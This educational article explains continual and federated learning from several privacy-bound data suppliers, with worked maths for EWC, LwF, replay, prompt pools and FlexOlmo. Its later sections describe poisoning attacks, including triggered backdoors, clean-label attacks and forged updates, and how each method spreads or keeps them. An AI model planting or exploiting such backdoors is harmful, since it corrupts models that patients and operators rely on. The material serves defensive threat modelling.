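# Continual learning from several data suppliers under privacy limits, and the risk of poisoned contributions

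## Learning from several suppliers without keeping their data

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on data that arrive in stages, while keeping what the model learned earlier. The data often come from several organisations. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers all hold records that could improve a shared model, but many are not allowed to hand them over permanently. Without an archive of past data, the model's operator finds it harder to preserve old abilities and to notice when an organisation has supplied damaging data, whether carelessly or on purpose.

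For example, five hospitals, A to E, might want a shared model that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Hospital A supplies its labelled images first, B follows some months later, then C, D and E. None lets anyone store its images after training. Each hospital is a *supplier*, a party whose data train the shared model. The block of data that the model trains on at each stage is a *task*, even though all five blocks here concern the same medical question.

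### Why new training damages old knowledge

A neural network turns an image into a prediction through a long series of arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called parameters, and a network often has millions of them. To train the network, the learner runs labelled images through it, computes a number called the loss, which grows with the errors, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

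While the learner trains on hospital B's X-rays, the loss includes no term for hospital A's, so the parameters change to fit B's images alone. The usual result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp decline in earlier abilities when a model trains only on new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that this surprised researchers. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. A few years later McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found drastic forgetting after only a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget far less.

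A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, can show the mechanism. Suppose hospital A's loss is $(u+v-2)^2$ and hospital B's is $(u-3)^2$. Training on A might stop at $u=1$, $v=1$, where A's loss is zero. Training on B then moves $u$ to 3 and leaves $v$ unchanged, because $v$ has no effect on B's loss, and A's loss rises to 4. Yet both losses are zero at $u=3$, $v=-1$, and training on them together would have found that solution. Real networks behave in much the same way. A network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both when the examples alternate, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of room in the model.

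A learner can resist forgetting by holding its parameters near their old values, but then it struggles to learn anything new. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between stability, how well a model keeps old knowledge, and plasticity, how readily it takes in new knowledge. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026), a paper on attacks against continual learners, states that too much stability blocks new learning, while too much plasticity erases old knowledge.

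Companies tend to avoid the problem by storing all their data and periodically retraining from scratch, which takes considerable computing power. The five hospitals have ruled that out, so their learner has to be exemplar-free, meaning it stores no examples from earlier tasks. It must use substitutes instead, such as a frozen copy of the old model.

The difficulty also depends on what changes from one hospital to the next. If all five label the same conditions but their scanners and patients differ, the problem is domain-incremental, meaning that the inputs change while the set of possible diagnoses stays the same. If hospital D adds tuberculosis, a diagnosis that A, B and C never labelled, the problem becomes class-incremental. The model must then choose among old and new diagnoses without being told which hospital's task an image belongs to.

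### Two ways to organise the training

A central learner can collect the images one hospital at a time. It trains on hospital A's X-rays and deletes them before collecting hospital B's. The operator sees every image at some point, but never has images from two hospitals at once.

Federated learning trains a shared model without transferring any images. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for use on mobile phones. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, which here are the suppliers. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own machines and data, then returns an *update*, the resulting change in the parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and starts the next round. The raw data never leave their owner, and McMahan and colleagues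 saw no reason to store the updates once the server had applied them.

Unlike phones, which are numerous and drop in and out, the hospitals in a federation are few, and each takes part under a lasting identity. Each also holds data that law or contract forbids it to release. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (Eslaminia, Nahrstedt and Shao, 2026) calls a federation of such organisations "cross-silo".

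In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) compared these approaches using a public collection of brain scans from ten institutions. They split the scans by institution and trained models to mark tumour tissue. They scored each model with the Dice coefficient, which measures how closely the region marked by the model overlaps with the region marked by experts. A perfect match scores 1. On validation images from all ten institutions, a model trained on the pooled data scored 0.862, a federated model scored 0.857, and models trained at a single institution averaged 0.733.

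The same experiments included a hybrid that resembles the five hospitals more closely. The institutions trained one after another, each passing on the model but not its images. After one pass, from the smallest data set to the largest, the model scored 0.825. The largest institution, which trained last, had scored 0.824 on its own, so the nine earlier institutions had added almost nothing to the score. This is consistent with what Sheller and colleagues found, that a single pass heavily favours the institution that trains last. Repeated cycles through the institutions raised the score to as much as 0.853, but only suppliers that remain available can take part in a second cycle.

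Sequential training is sometimes the better choice. *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* evaluated five algorithms on accuracy and efficiency and found the sequential ones better overall in most scenarios. Forgetting still occurred in those experiments, and according to the study it needs particular attention with larger and more varied data.

### How the server combines the updates

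The standard rule is federated averaging. Let $w_t$ stand for the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ for the parameters that participant $k$ reaches after training on its own $n_k$ examples. Its update is $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. With $K$ participants in the round and $n = n_1 + \dots + n_K$ examples between them, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

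McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the participants' whole models, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$. The two forms agree because the weights add up to one.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C, all honest, take part in a round, and follow a single parameter whose current value is 1.00.

| Participant | Images | Weight | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5,000 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
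| Hospital B | 3,000 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Hospital C | 2,000 | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Sum | 10,000 | 1.0 | | +0.09 |

The new value is 1.09. Hospital B's images shifted the value in the opposite direction, but Hospital A's larger contribution outweighed that shift. The server calculates every other parameter the same way.

The weights give every image equal influence, whichever hospital holds it, when each participant takes just one training step using all of its images at once. The weighted average of these steps then equals the step that a central learner would have taken on the pooled images. In practice, participants take many steps between rounds to save communication, and the equality no longer holds exactly. McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging still works in that case, using two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 examples.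 When the two started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. For this reason, federated averaging gives all participants the same starting model in each round.

The formula includes no check that an update is honest. The server has no images to count, so it relies on the participant to report even $n_k$. The original paper lists clients that send corrupted updates among the practical deployment problems that are beyond its scope.

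### When the participants' data also change

Ordinary federated learning assumes that each participant's data stay much the same from round to round. But a hospital's data change when it replaces scanners, revises diagnostic criteria or encounters new diseases. Federated continual learning is federated learning in which the tasks change over time. Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning*, define it by three requirements: raw data never leave the participants, the model learns new information without retraining from scratch, and it keeps its performance on earlier tasks.

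Forgetting now has two sources. Training a hospital's model on this year's images overwrites what it learned from last year's, and averaging five dissimilar models on a server can weaken what each of them did well. *Federated Continual Learning via Knowledge Fusion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls these temporal and spatial forgetting and attributes both to the whole data set never being available at once. Each also worsens the other, because every hospital starts its next task from the averaged model.

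The federation's membership can also change. Eslaminia and colleagues study a site that joins after the established sites have finished their work and disconnected. The new site inherits a model, and perhaps some numerical summaries of the old classes, and has to extend the model using a few dozen unlabelled records of its own. If hospital E joined after the other four had disconnected, it could not ask them to check whether the model still worked on their patients.

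### Poisoned contributions and the missing evidence

So far we have assumed that every hospital is honest. *Poisoning* means deliberately corrupting training data or updates to change the trained model. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes several aims, two of which matter most for the hospitals. An *availability attack* lowers the model's overall accuracy until nobody can rely on it. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored X-ray model might read ordinary images correctly but report healthy lungs whenever a particular small mark appears in the image.

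Attackers have already exploited models that keep learning from outsiders. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay and large e-mail campaigns meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Tay learned from its Twitter conversations in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. NIST also describes poisoning as difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, but a supplier gets some of that control when it is invited to contribute data.

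The obvious response is to check each contribution before accepting it, but the privacy rule makes this harder. Deleting images protects patients because nobody can later steal, sell or reuse them, although the trained parameters may still reveal some facts about the patients. But many checks on training data work by comparison. One early procedure that NIST describes adds a sample to the training set and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. To apply that to hospital D's images, the operator would need trustworthy test images covering everything the model is meant to handle, including what it learned from A, B and C, whose images have been deleted.

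*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a central learner that trains on several suppliers' data in turn without keeping it. Such a learner can monitor accuracy only on the current task, normally with a validation set held back from the same delivery. If the supplier corrupted the delivery, the validation images are corrupted too, so this check can miss the poisoning. In the paper's experiments, the scores on poisoned validation images looked reasonable while accuracy on clean images of the same classes was much worse. Training without the other tasks' data also makes the harm greater. When Pawlak and colleagues trained on all the data together, poisoning one portion hardly affected the other classes, because clean examples of those classes were present throughout. When they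 trained on the tasks in sequence, the damage could spread to tasks before and after the poisoned one.

A federated server has even less information, since it receives parameter changes and no images. A similar problem can arise without an attacker. *Machine Learning Tools for Image-Based Glioma Grading*, a review of software for assessing brain tumours, mentions that researchers without access to the training data may struggle to interpret unexpected results.

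Unexpected results are common among honest hospitals too. A *distribution shift* is a change in the kind of data received, whether honest or malicious. *Federated Continual Learning* (Hamedi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2025) distinguishes differences in the inputs from differences in how suppliers generate or label them. An older scanner would produce different inputs, and a stricter habit of diagnosing pneumonia would produce different labels. Either could make an honest hospital's contribution stand out, and an operator who rejected everything unusual would exclude the patients the model most needs to learn about.

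The server could compare the updates with one another, but the updates can also reveal private data. Yang and colleagues cite attacks that recover original training data, including high-resolution images, from the gradients that participants send. Some federations therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the worked example above, the server would receive only the combined increase of 0.09 in the parameter, which would not show that hospital B had pulled it down.

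## Choosing how the model will remember earlier suppliers

An exemplar-free learner can replace deleted data with a record of which parameters mattered, a copy of the old model, a generator that produces imitation data, or small added components that later training does not change. All of these preserve whatever the model learned, including anything it learned from a poisoned task. The choice of method therefore affects how far one bad contribution spreads, how long it lasts and whether anyone can remove it.

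### Penalising changes to important parameters

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls each parameter toward its old value like a spring, with more force on the parameters that matter most to the earlier task. EWC relies on large networks having many different parameter settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for hospital B's images probably exists close to hospital A's solution.

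After training on hospital A's images, the learner saves the final value $a_i$ of each parameter $\theta_i$ and estimates the parameter's importance, $F_i$. It can then delete the images. While training on hospital B's, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2 .$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on B's images and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a parameter. Common implementations run some of the old examples through the trained model, compute the slope of each example's loss with respect to the parameter, and average the squared slopes.

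Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels in its own way, applied identically to every image. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every parameter reduced the forgetting but restricted the network too much for it to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly.

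EWC treats the parameters as if they acted independently, so it can miss a better solution. In the earlier two-parameter example, hospital A's loss was $(u+v-2)^2$, hospital B's was $(u-3)^2$, and plain training on B raised A's loss from 0 to 4. With $\lambda=1$ and importances equal to the second derivatives of A's loss, EWC stops at $u=2$, $v=1$, where each hospital's loss is 1. This is an improvement, but both losses are zero at $u=3$, $v=-1$. EWC misses that point because it doesn't store how pairs of parameters interact, and so has no record that raising $u$ leaves A's loss unchanged when $v$ falls by the same amount.

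### What the penalty does with a poisoned task

A single parameter is enough to show how EWC handles poison. Suppose the old optimum is 0 and the importance weight $\lambda F$ is 4. The new task's loss is half the squared distance from its own optimum $c$. The learner minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-c)^2 + \tfrac{4}{2}(\theta-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta = \frac{c+4a}{5},$$

where $a$ is the anchor, the old value to which the penalty ties the parameter.

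| Task | Anchor | Task's own optimum | Result with EWC | Result without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest task | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Poisoned task instead | 0 | −10 | −2 | −10 |
| Honest task after the poisoned one | −2 | 1 | −1.4 | 1 |

The penalty at first limits the damage, because the poisoned task moves the parameter to −2 instead of −10. But −2 then becomes the anchor, and the same penalty pulls the parameter back toward it, so the next honest task raises the parameter only to −1.4. Without a penalty, that task would have erased the poison completely, along with everything else the model had learned from earlier tasks. If the anchor moves after every task and the penalty weight stays at 4, it takes five honest tasks in a row to bring the parameter back above zero.

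The result depends on how the learner handles a third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues allow a separate penalty for each earlier task. Anchors at 0 and −2, each with weight 4, would let the next honest task recover to about −0.78. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objects that this counts the first task twice, because the pull towards 0 already shaped the second anchor. He instead derives a single penalty anchored at the latest parameters, with the importances added together. In the example, the poisoned task's own loss contributes an importance of 1, so the total is 5 and the next honest task reaches −1.5, the same result as training on all three tasks together. Huszár's rule imitates joint training more faithfully, so it also gives the poisoned task the full influence it would have had in joint training.

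Huszár also describes a version with separate penalties whose centres correct for the double counting. The poisoned task's centre would then be −10. If the operator later identified that task as malicious and dropped its penalty, the next honest task would settle at 0.2, the same value as without the poison. Huszár designed this version for revisiting old data sets. Recovery from poisoning would be less exact in a real network, where the learner measures later importances at parameters that the poison has already shifted. Separate penalties also take more storage. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) notes that they require the saved parameters and importances of every task, whereas Huszár's single penalty takes the same space however many tasks there are.

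Corrupted data can also distort the importance weights, which the one-parameter example held fixed. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained a small network on 512 points after randomly flipping 5% of their labels. The mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the total importance. The network fitted them badly, so their slopes were steep, and squaring the slopes exaggerated the difference. Wiest's revised weighting largely removes the effect of each point's error size and reduced the mislabelled points' share to 5.4%. If the same distortion raised the poisoned anchor's weight from 4 to 40 in the one-parameter example, the next honest task would recover only to −1.93.

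Random flips differ from an attack. The reasoning also implies that standard EWC would give poisoned examples little protection from later training once the network has learned to fit them well, because their slopes are then shallow. Wiest's correction would protect them about as much as any other examples, unless the fit is so close that their slopes almost vanish.

EWC remains a common point of comparison. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that shares the original paper's title, reports that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on two digit benchmarks but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. Wiest's tests are harder. On ten successive sets of twenty image classes, a pretrained network reached 28.1% accuracy without protection, 64.2% with EWC and 66.2% with the revised version, compared with 82.0% for joint training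 on all the data. On a sequence of three language tasks, the score was 0.570 with or without EWC, compared with 0.639 for joint training.

### Copying the old model's answers

Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the model's outputs without directly constraining its parameters. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced it to add a task to an image classifier using only images from the new task. Before training on hospital B's X-rays, the learner runs them through the old model and records its output probabilities. It then trains on B's labels with an extra loss term that grows as the model's outputs drift from the recorded ones. A larger weight on that term favours the old task at the expense of the new one.

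The extra term uses knowledge distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Full probabilities contain more information than a single label. Suppose the old model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.25 for fluid around the lungs and 0.05 for neither. Learners often soften such values by raising each to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses $T=2$, which would change the three values to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14 and give the less likely answers more influence on training. The paper also extends LwF from two tasks to longer sequences by adding a distillation term for each earlier task.

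The old model gives answers only about the new images. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) warns that these images may represent the older tasks poorly, and that the method helps when old and new images look alike. If hospital A treats adults and hospital B treats children, B's X-rays may not keep the model's readings of adult lungs from drifting. A malicious supplier has a further advantage because it chooses the images the old model is run on.

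Wrong labels have much the same effect as in the EWC example. If the old model gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia and hospital D deliberately labels such images healthy, training settles at 0.45, halfway between the label and the old model's recorded answer. This assumes equal weight on both loss terms, no softening and a model free to fit the image exactly. The damaged model then becomes the reference for hospital E. Even if E labels similar images correctly, training settles halfway between 0.45 and 1, at about 0.73, instead of the 0.95 it would have reached without D's contribution.

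This calculation assumes that all the hospitals share one set of outputs. In Li and Hoiem's original design, each task has its own outputs, so poison can affect the old answers only through the layers the tasks share. Distillation on Hospital E's honest images never directly rehearses a backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger. The backdoor may still survive if training does not change the parameters that produce it.

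### Generating imitation data

Generative replay replaces the deleted images with synthetic ones. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its usual form. While hospital A's X-rays are available, the learner trains a classifier and a generator, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. When hospital B's X-rays arrive, the generator produces imitations of A's and the old classifier labels them. The learner then trains a new classifier and a new generator on B's real images mixed with the imitations, so that the process can be repeated when hospital C's X-rays arrive.

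By the time hospital E contributes, the imitations of hospital A's images are copies of copies, and any features that an early generator missed are lost. Medical images also contain small details that matter for diagnosis and are hard to reproduce. Replay also requires the learner to train a second large network at every stage.

Replay has an advantage in resisting a poisoned task. Clean examples of the other classes limited the damage when Pawlak and colleagues trained on all the data together, and synthetic examples should provide some of the same protection if they resemble the originals. But the generator later learns to imitate the poisoned supplier's images too. If a trigger appears in enough of them, the generator may reproduce it, and the poisoned classifier would label the synthetic images as the attacker wants. Every later round of training would then teach the model the backdoor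 again.

A generator can also memorise parts of its training images. A hospital that forbids storing X-rays would need to decide whether to allow storing a network that can produce close imitations of them.

### Adding prompts to a frozen model

Prompt methods freeze the parameters of a large pretrained network. For images, the network is usually a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A prompt is a short series of extra vectors that the learner inserts alongside the patch vectors. Training adjusts the prompts until the frozen network's output suits the new task.

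*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced L2P, which keeps a pool of prompts and selects a few for each image. Every prompt has a key, another vector that the learner trains. The selection takes three steps:

1. The learner runs the X-ray through the frozen network without any prompts and takes the network's summary of the image. This vector is the query.
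2. It compares the query with every key by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
3. It adds the prompts with the closest keys to the input and runs the network again to obtain a diagnosis.

If the query is (0.8, 0.6) and the three keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8, so a learner that selects two prompts would use the first two. A term in the training loss moves the selected keys closer to the query, so similar images come to use the same prompts. Very different images use other prompts, which limits forgetting. The learner never needs a label for the task an image came from.

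The pool takes up little space. It holds ten prompts of five vectors each, plus ten keys, and each vector and key has 768 numbers. That makes 46,080 numbers in total, compared with roughly 86 million parameters in a standard vision transformer. The larger burden is computation, because the network runs twice for each image.

Two later methods change how tasks share the prompts. DualPrompt, which the same research group published in 2022, has a general prompt trained on every task and an expert prompt for each task. For each new image, the learner adds the general prompt and the expert prompt whose key is closest. CODA-Prompt, which Smith and colleagues proposed later that year, replaces this selection with a sum of all the prompts, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. Another trained vector determines which parts of the query count in each comparison. The sum changes smoothly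 as the keys change, so the classification loss can train the keys directly. For each new task, CODA-Prompt adds prompts and freezes the old ones.

These differences determine how far the effects of a poisoned task can spread. In L2P, hospital D's images can alter any prompt selected for them, including prompts also used for hospital A's patients. Such overlap is likely when the hospitals all supply chest X-rays, because their queries will often be similar. DualPrompt confines most of D's influence to D's own expert prompt, but D's data also trains the general prompt and the final classifier. An X-ray from hospital A can still receive D's expert prompt if its query is closest to D's key.

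Isolation also preserves the poison, because later suppliers do not train D's expert prompt and so cannot overwrite it. Researchers have shown that prompt pools can hold backdoors. An operator who identifies the bad task can delete its expert prompt, but the changes to the shared parts remain. Whoever trained the frozen network is effectively another supplier, and the operator may know nothing about the data they used.

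Interest in prompts has since spread to federated learning. The survey *Federated Continual Learning for Edge-AI* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) has a separate category for prompt-based methods.

### Remembering across a federation

A federated server has no images to train a generator on. Participants could train generators themselves, but Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which standard federated algorithms made this training unstable when participants' data differed. "Data-free" methods avoid the problem by training the generator against the shared model. The server adjusts the generator until the model classifies the synthetic images as old classes with high confidence.

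Wang and colleagues describe two examples from 2023. In MFCL, the server trains the generator to produce a balanced mixture of classes. Training it on the server saves the participants computation and requires no access to their private data. TARGET also uses a generator to produce synthetic data, and it distils knowledge of the old tasks from the previous shared model. It stores no private data and needs no additional data set.

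A generator trained this way has a privacy advantage because it uses no patient images. Anything it reveals about patients was already recoverable from the shared model. But the shared model is also its only source of information about earlier suppliers' data. If a poisoned update has made the model confuse two diagnoses, the synthetic images will reflect that confusion, and the server has no real images to correct it.

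Federations can adapt EWC too. Gholizade and colleagues describe rules for combining updates that take each parameter's importance into account, so that new training does not overwrite earlier knowledge. If participants calculate those importances themselves, the server cannot verify them, just as it cannot verify the number of images a participant claims to have.

FedWeIT takes a different approach and divides the parameters according to who uses them. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues introduced it in *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer* (2020). For each task, a participant builds its parameters as

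$$\theta = m \odot B + A + \sum_j \alpha_j A_j .$$

$B$ is a shared base that the server averages across participants. The mask $m$ controls how much of each base parameter the participant uses, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. $A$ holds the participant's own parameters for this task, and training pushes most of them to zero to reduce communication. Each $A_j$ is a set of task-specific parameters from another participant, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the receiving participant learns for it. For a single parameter with a base value of 1.0, a mask of 0.5, an own value of 0.2 and one borrowed value of 0.4 with weight 0.3, the result is $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.82$.

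Hamedi and colleagues classify FedWeIT as task-incremental, which means the model is given the task each image belongs to. This suits a hospital that always uses its own settings, but is less useful for a single model that must diagnose patients from anywhere.

An honest participant learns $\alpha_j$ from its own data, so it can learn to ignore borrowed parameters that make its results worse. This does not protect against a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, because the participant's data would not reveal it. The operator can delete a malicious participant's $A_j$, but that participant's contributions to the averaged base $B$ are mixed with everyone else's.

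### Training separate modules and joining them later

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates the contributions more completely. FlexOlmo is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities that uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token (a word or piece of a word). Each data owner trains its own expert and sends it to the operator but keeps the data.

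All the owners start from the same public model. Each owner copies the model's expert in every layer, trains the copies on its own text, and keeps everything else frozen, including the original experts. Because each copy trains alongside the same frozen original, it learns to work with that original and, indirectly, with the other owners' modules. A version without this step averaged 38.8 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 46.7 with it. Neither figure includes an optional final tuning of the router.

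Routers usually learn from everyone's data together, which the owners cannot allow. Each owner therefore trains only a single vector $r_i$ for its own module, starting from the average of numerical summaries of its documents. The operator joins the model by stacking these vectors. Owner $i$'s module competes for a token with internal representation $x$ when

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x ,$$

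where $r_{\text{pub}}$ belongs to the public expert. The negative number $b_i$ raises the threshold, because each module has learned to compete with the public expert but never with the other owners' modules.

Shi and colleagues tested the design on public text and seven collections, such as news, code and academic papers, that stood in for private data. The joined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method they tested. In a smaller experiment with four collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. That was higher than a model trained without data restrictions using the same amount of computation (46.3), but lower than one using twice as much (51.5), so keeping the data separate still lowered performance. The joined model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token, whereas the public model has 7 billion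 in total.

In this design, owners do not train on top of one another's work, so a poisoned module cannot corrupt the others or become the starting point for the next owner. The operator can test a module alone, or compare the model's answers with and without it. Neither check is possible if a server keeps only an average of the updates. The joined model can still behave badly whenever it uses the poisoned module, and the owner influences how often that happens by training the module's router vector. The main experiments assumed every owner was honest, so they do not measure this risk.

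Removing an owner's data is much easier than with the other methods. The operator deletes the owner's module and its router vector, and that data no longer affects the model's answers. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, performance fell on news writing and barely changed on unrelated tasks. However, the operator may have chosen to tune all the router vectors together after joining the modules, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. In that case, the remaining vectors could retain some influence from the removed owner unless the operator restores the untuned vectors or repeats the tuning without that owner.

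Owners still disclose some information about their data when they share trained parameters. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether ten attempts to continue each one closely reproduced the original text. They did for 1.6% of documents with a model trained directly on the collection, 0.7% with FlexOlmo and 0.1% with a model not trained on it. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which adds controlled noise so that no single record has much effect on the parameters.

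Separate modules suit the five hospitals if being able to withdraw a contribution matters more than the extra computation needed to run a larger model. FlexOlmo's results are for text, though, so a comparable X-ray system would need its own tests. EWC and LwF use a single shared model, which takes less computation, but without saved checkpoints or per-task records the hospitals would be unlikely to separate one contribution from the rest.

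| Method | What it stores | What it costs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old parameters and an importance value for each, combined or per task | Little extra computation; storage grows with separate penalties | Statistics derived from earlier data; corrupted examples can distort the importances |
| LwF | A copy of the previous model | An extra pass of the new data through the old model | Old knowledge to drift when new images differ; a poisoned model becomes the next reference |
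| Generative replay | A generator and the previous classifier | Training a second large network at every stage | Possible near-copies of private images; the generator may reproduce triggers |
| Prompt pools | Prompts, keys and a frozen pretrained network | Very little storage; two runs of the network per image | Patients to another supplier's prompts; the system to faults in the pretrained network |
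| Data-free federated replay (MFCL, TARGET) | A generator and the previous shared model | Generator training and rehearsal on synthetic data | Whatever the shared model reveals; errors in that model pass into the synthetic data |
| FedWeIT | A shared base, masks and task-specific parameters | Storing and sending parameters for every participant's tasks | Task-specific parameters to other participants; the shared base to every participant's updates |
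| FlexOlmo | A public model and a separate module and router vector for each owner | A larger model and more computation per answer | A small share of training text to extraction; users to any module the router selects |

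## Stating what an untrusted supplier could do

An operator cannot prepare for every attack, so it first writes a threat model, which states what an attacker could do and would want. The operator uses it to decide which published attacks matter and which defences are worth using. Some attacks need only one delivery of bad images, while others require a copy of the current model, samples of another supplier's data or control over several tasks.

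### What the supplier controls and sees

Every supplier controls its own data and labels. REMINDER's *Detailed report on vulnerabilities of existing approaches to an array of attacks* (2024) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which change the labels, from clean-label attacks, which alter the inputs and leave the labels correct. If hospital D labeled pneumonia cases as healthy, a radiologist who reread a sample of its X-rays might notice. A clean-label attack would pass that check because every label would be correct.

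A federated participant may also control the update it sends, which gives it more freedom than controlling only its data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function $\max(x,y)$, which returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to $x$ is 1 when $x$ is larger and 0 when $x$ is smaller, so no choice of data can produce a slope of 50, but a participant that writes the update itself can send 50 or any other number.

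Some attackers are not suppliers themselves. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on AI agents, distinguishes three cases: poisoned training examples, a base model that already contains a backdoor, and a poisoned environment, where the attacker cannot touch the training examples but can corrupt their source. In the last case, an attacker might tamper with an honest hospital's scanner software. Whoever writes the training code for all the participants could alter every update at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such an insider would probably control the server too, which puts the case outside the usual threat model for federated learning.

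Suppliers differ in how much they can see. A federated participant receives the current parameters in every round it joins. A supplier that only sends data may never receive them, and Pawlak and colleagues assume that it knows neither the model nor when the learner will train on its data. Hospital D would probably know more. The hospitals are building the model to use it, so D might already have the version trained on A, B and C's images, and it would know from the agreement when its turn came.

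The assumption that an attacker can see other suppliers' information is harder to justify. Some attacks on federated learning require the honest participants' updates from the same round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider this impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant before preparing its own update and might miss the deadline.

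### How often it contributes and what it wants

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, show why a threat model should state how often the attacker poisons data. Their attacker poisons $K$ tasks in a sequence of $T$, altering each by an amount whose mean squared size is at most $M$. An attack is *infrequent* if $K$ stays below a fixed number however long the sequence runs, and *frequent* if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$. An attack is *bounded* if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$. A *shifted* attack pushes the data in some direction on average, while a *non-shifted* one adds noise that averages to zero.

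Their results apply to learners that penalise parameter changes, as EWC does. With suitable defences, the gap between the model's loss and the best achievable loss shrinks towards zero if attacks are infrequent, or if they are frequent but bounded and non-shifted. If attacks are frequent and either shifted or unbounded, in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee this.

A hospital that delivers once is an infrequent attacker at worst. If the five hospitals took turns indefinitely, D would supply every fifth task, so $K$ would be $T/5$ and the attack would count as frequent. If D labelled a certain faint shadow as healthy every time, the learner could not tell whether D was malicious or applied a stricter standard for diagnosis. Hu and Duan's impossibility proof relies on the same ambiguity between malicious and legitimate shifts. The theory describes long sequences and gives no threshold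 for five or ten tasks, but it suggests that an operator should review a supplier before accepting repeated deliveries.

An attacker may have a narrower aim than general damage. Liu and Ditzler's *PACOL* (2023) studies an attacker that makes the model forget one chosen earlier task, while the model's performance on other tasks may seem unaffected. A commercial rival might settle for a small loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service whose accuracy falls from 85% to around 80%. Without a reliable benchmark, its owner would assume that 80% was the best the service could achieve.

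REMINDER includes free-riders, participants that do not want to harm the model but train on only a small part of their data, or send random noise, to get the shared model with less work. Their missing work matters more in a small federation.

### Dishonest, compromised or careless

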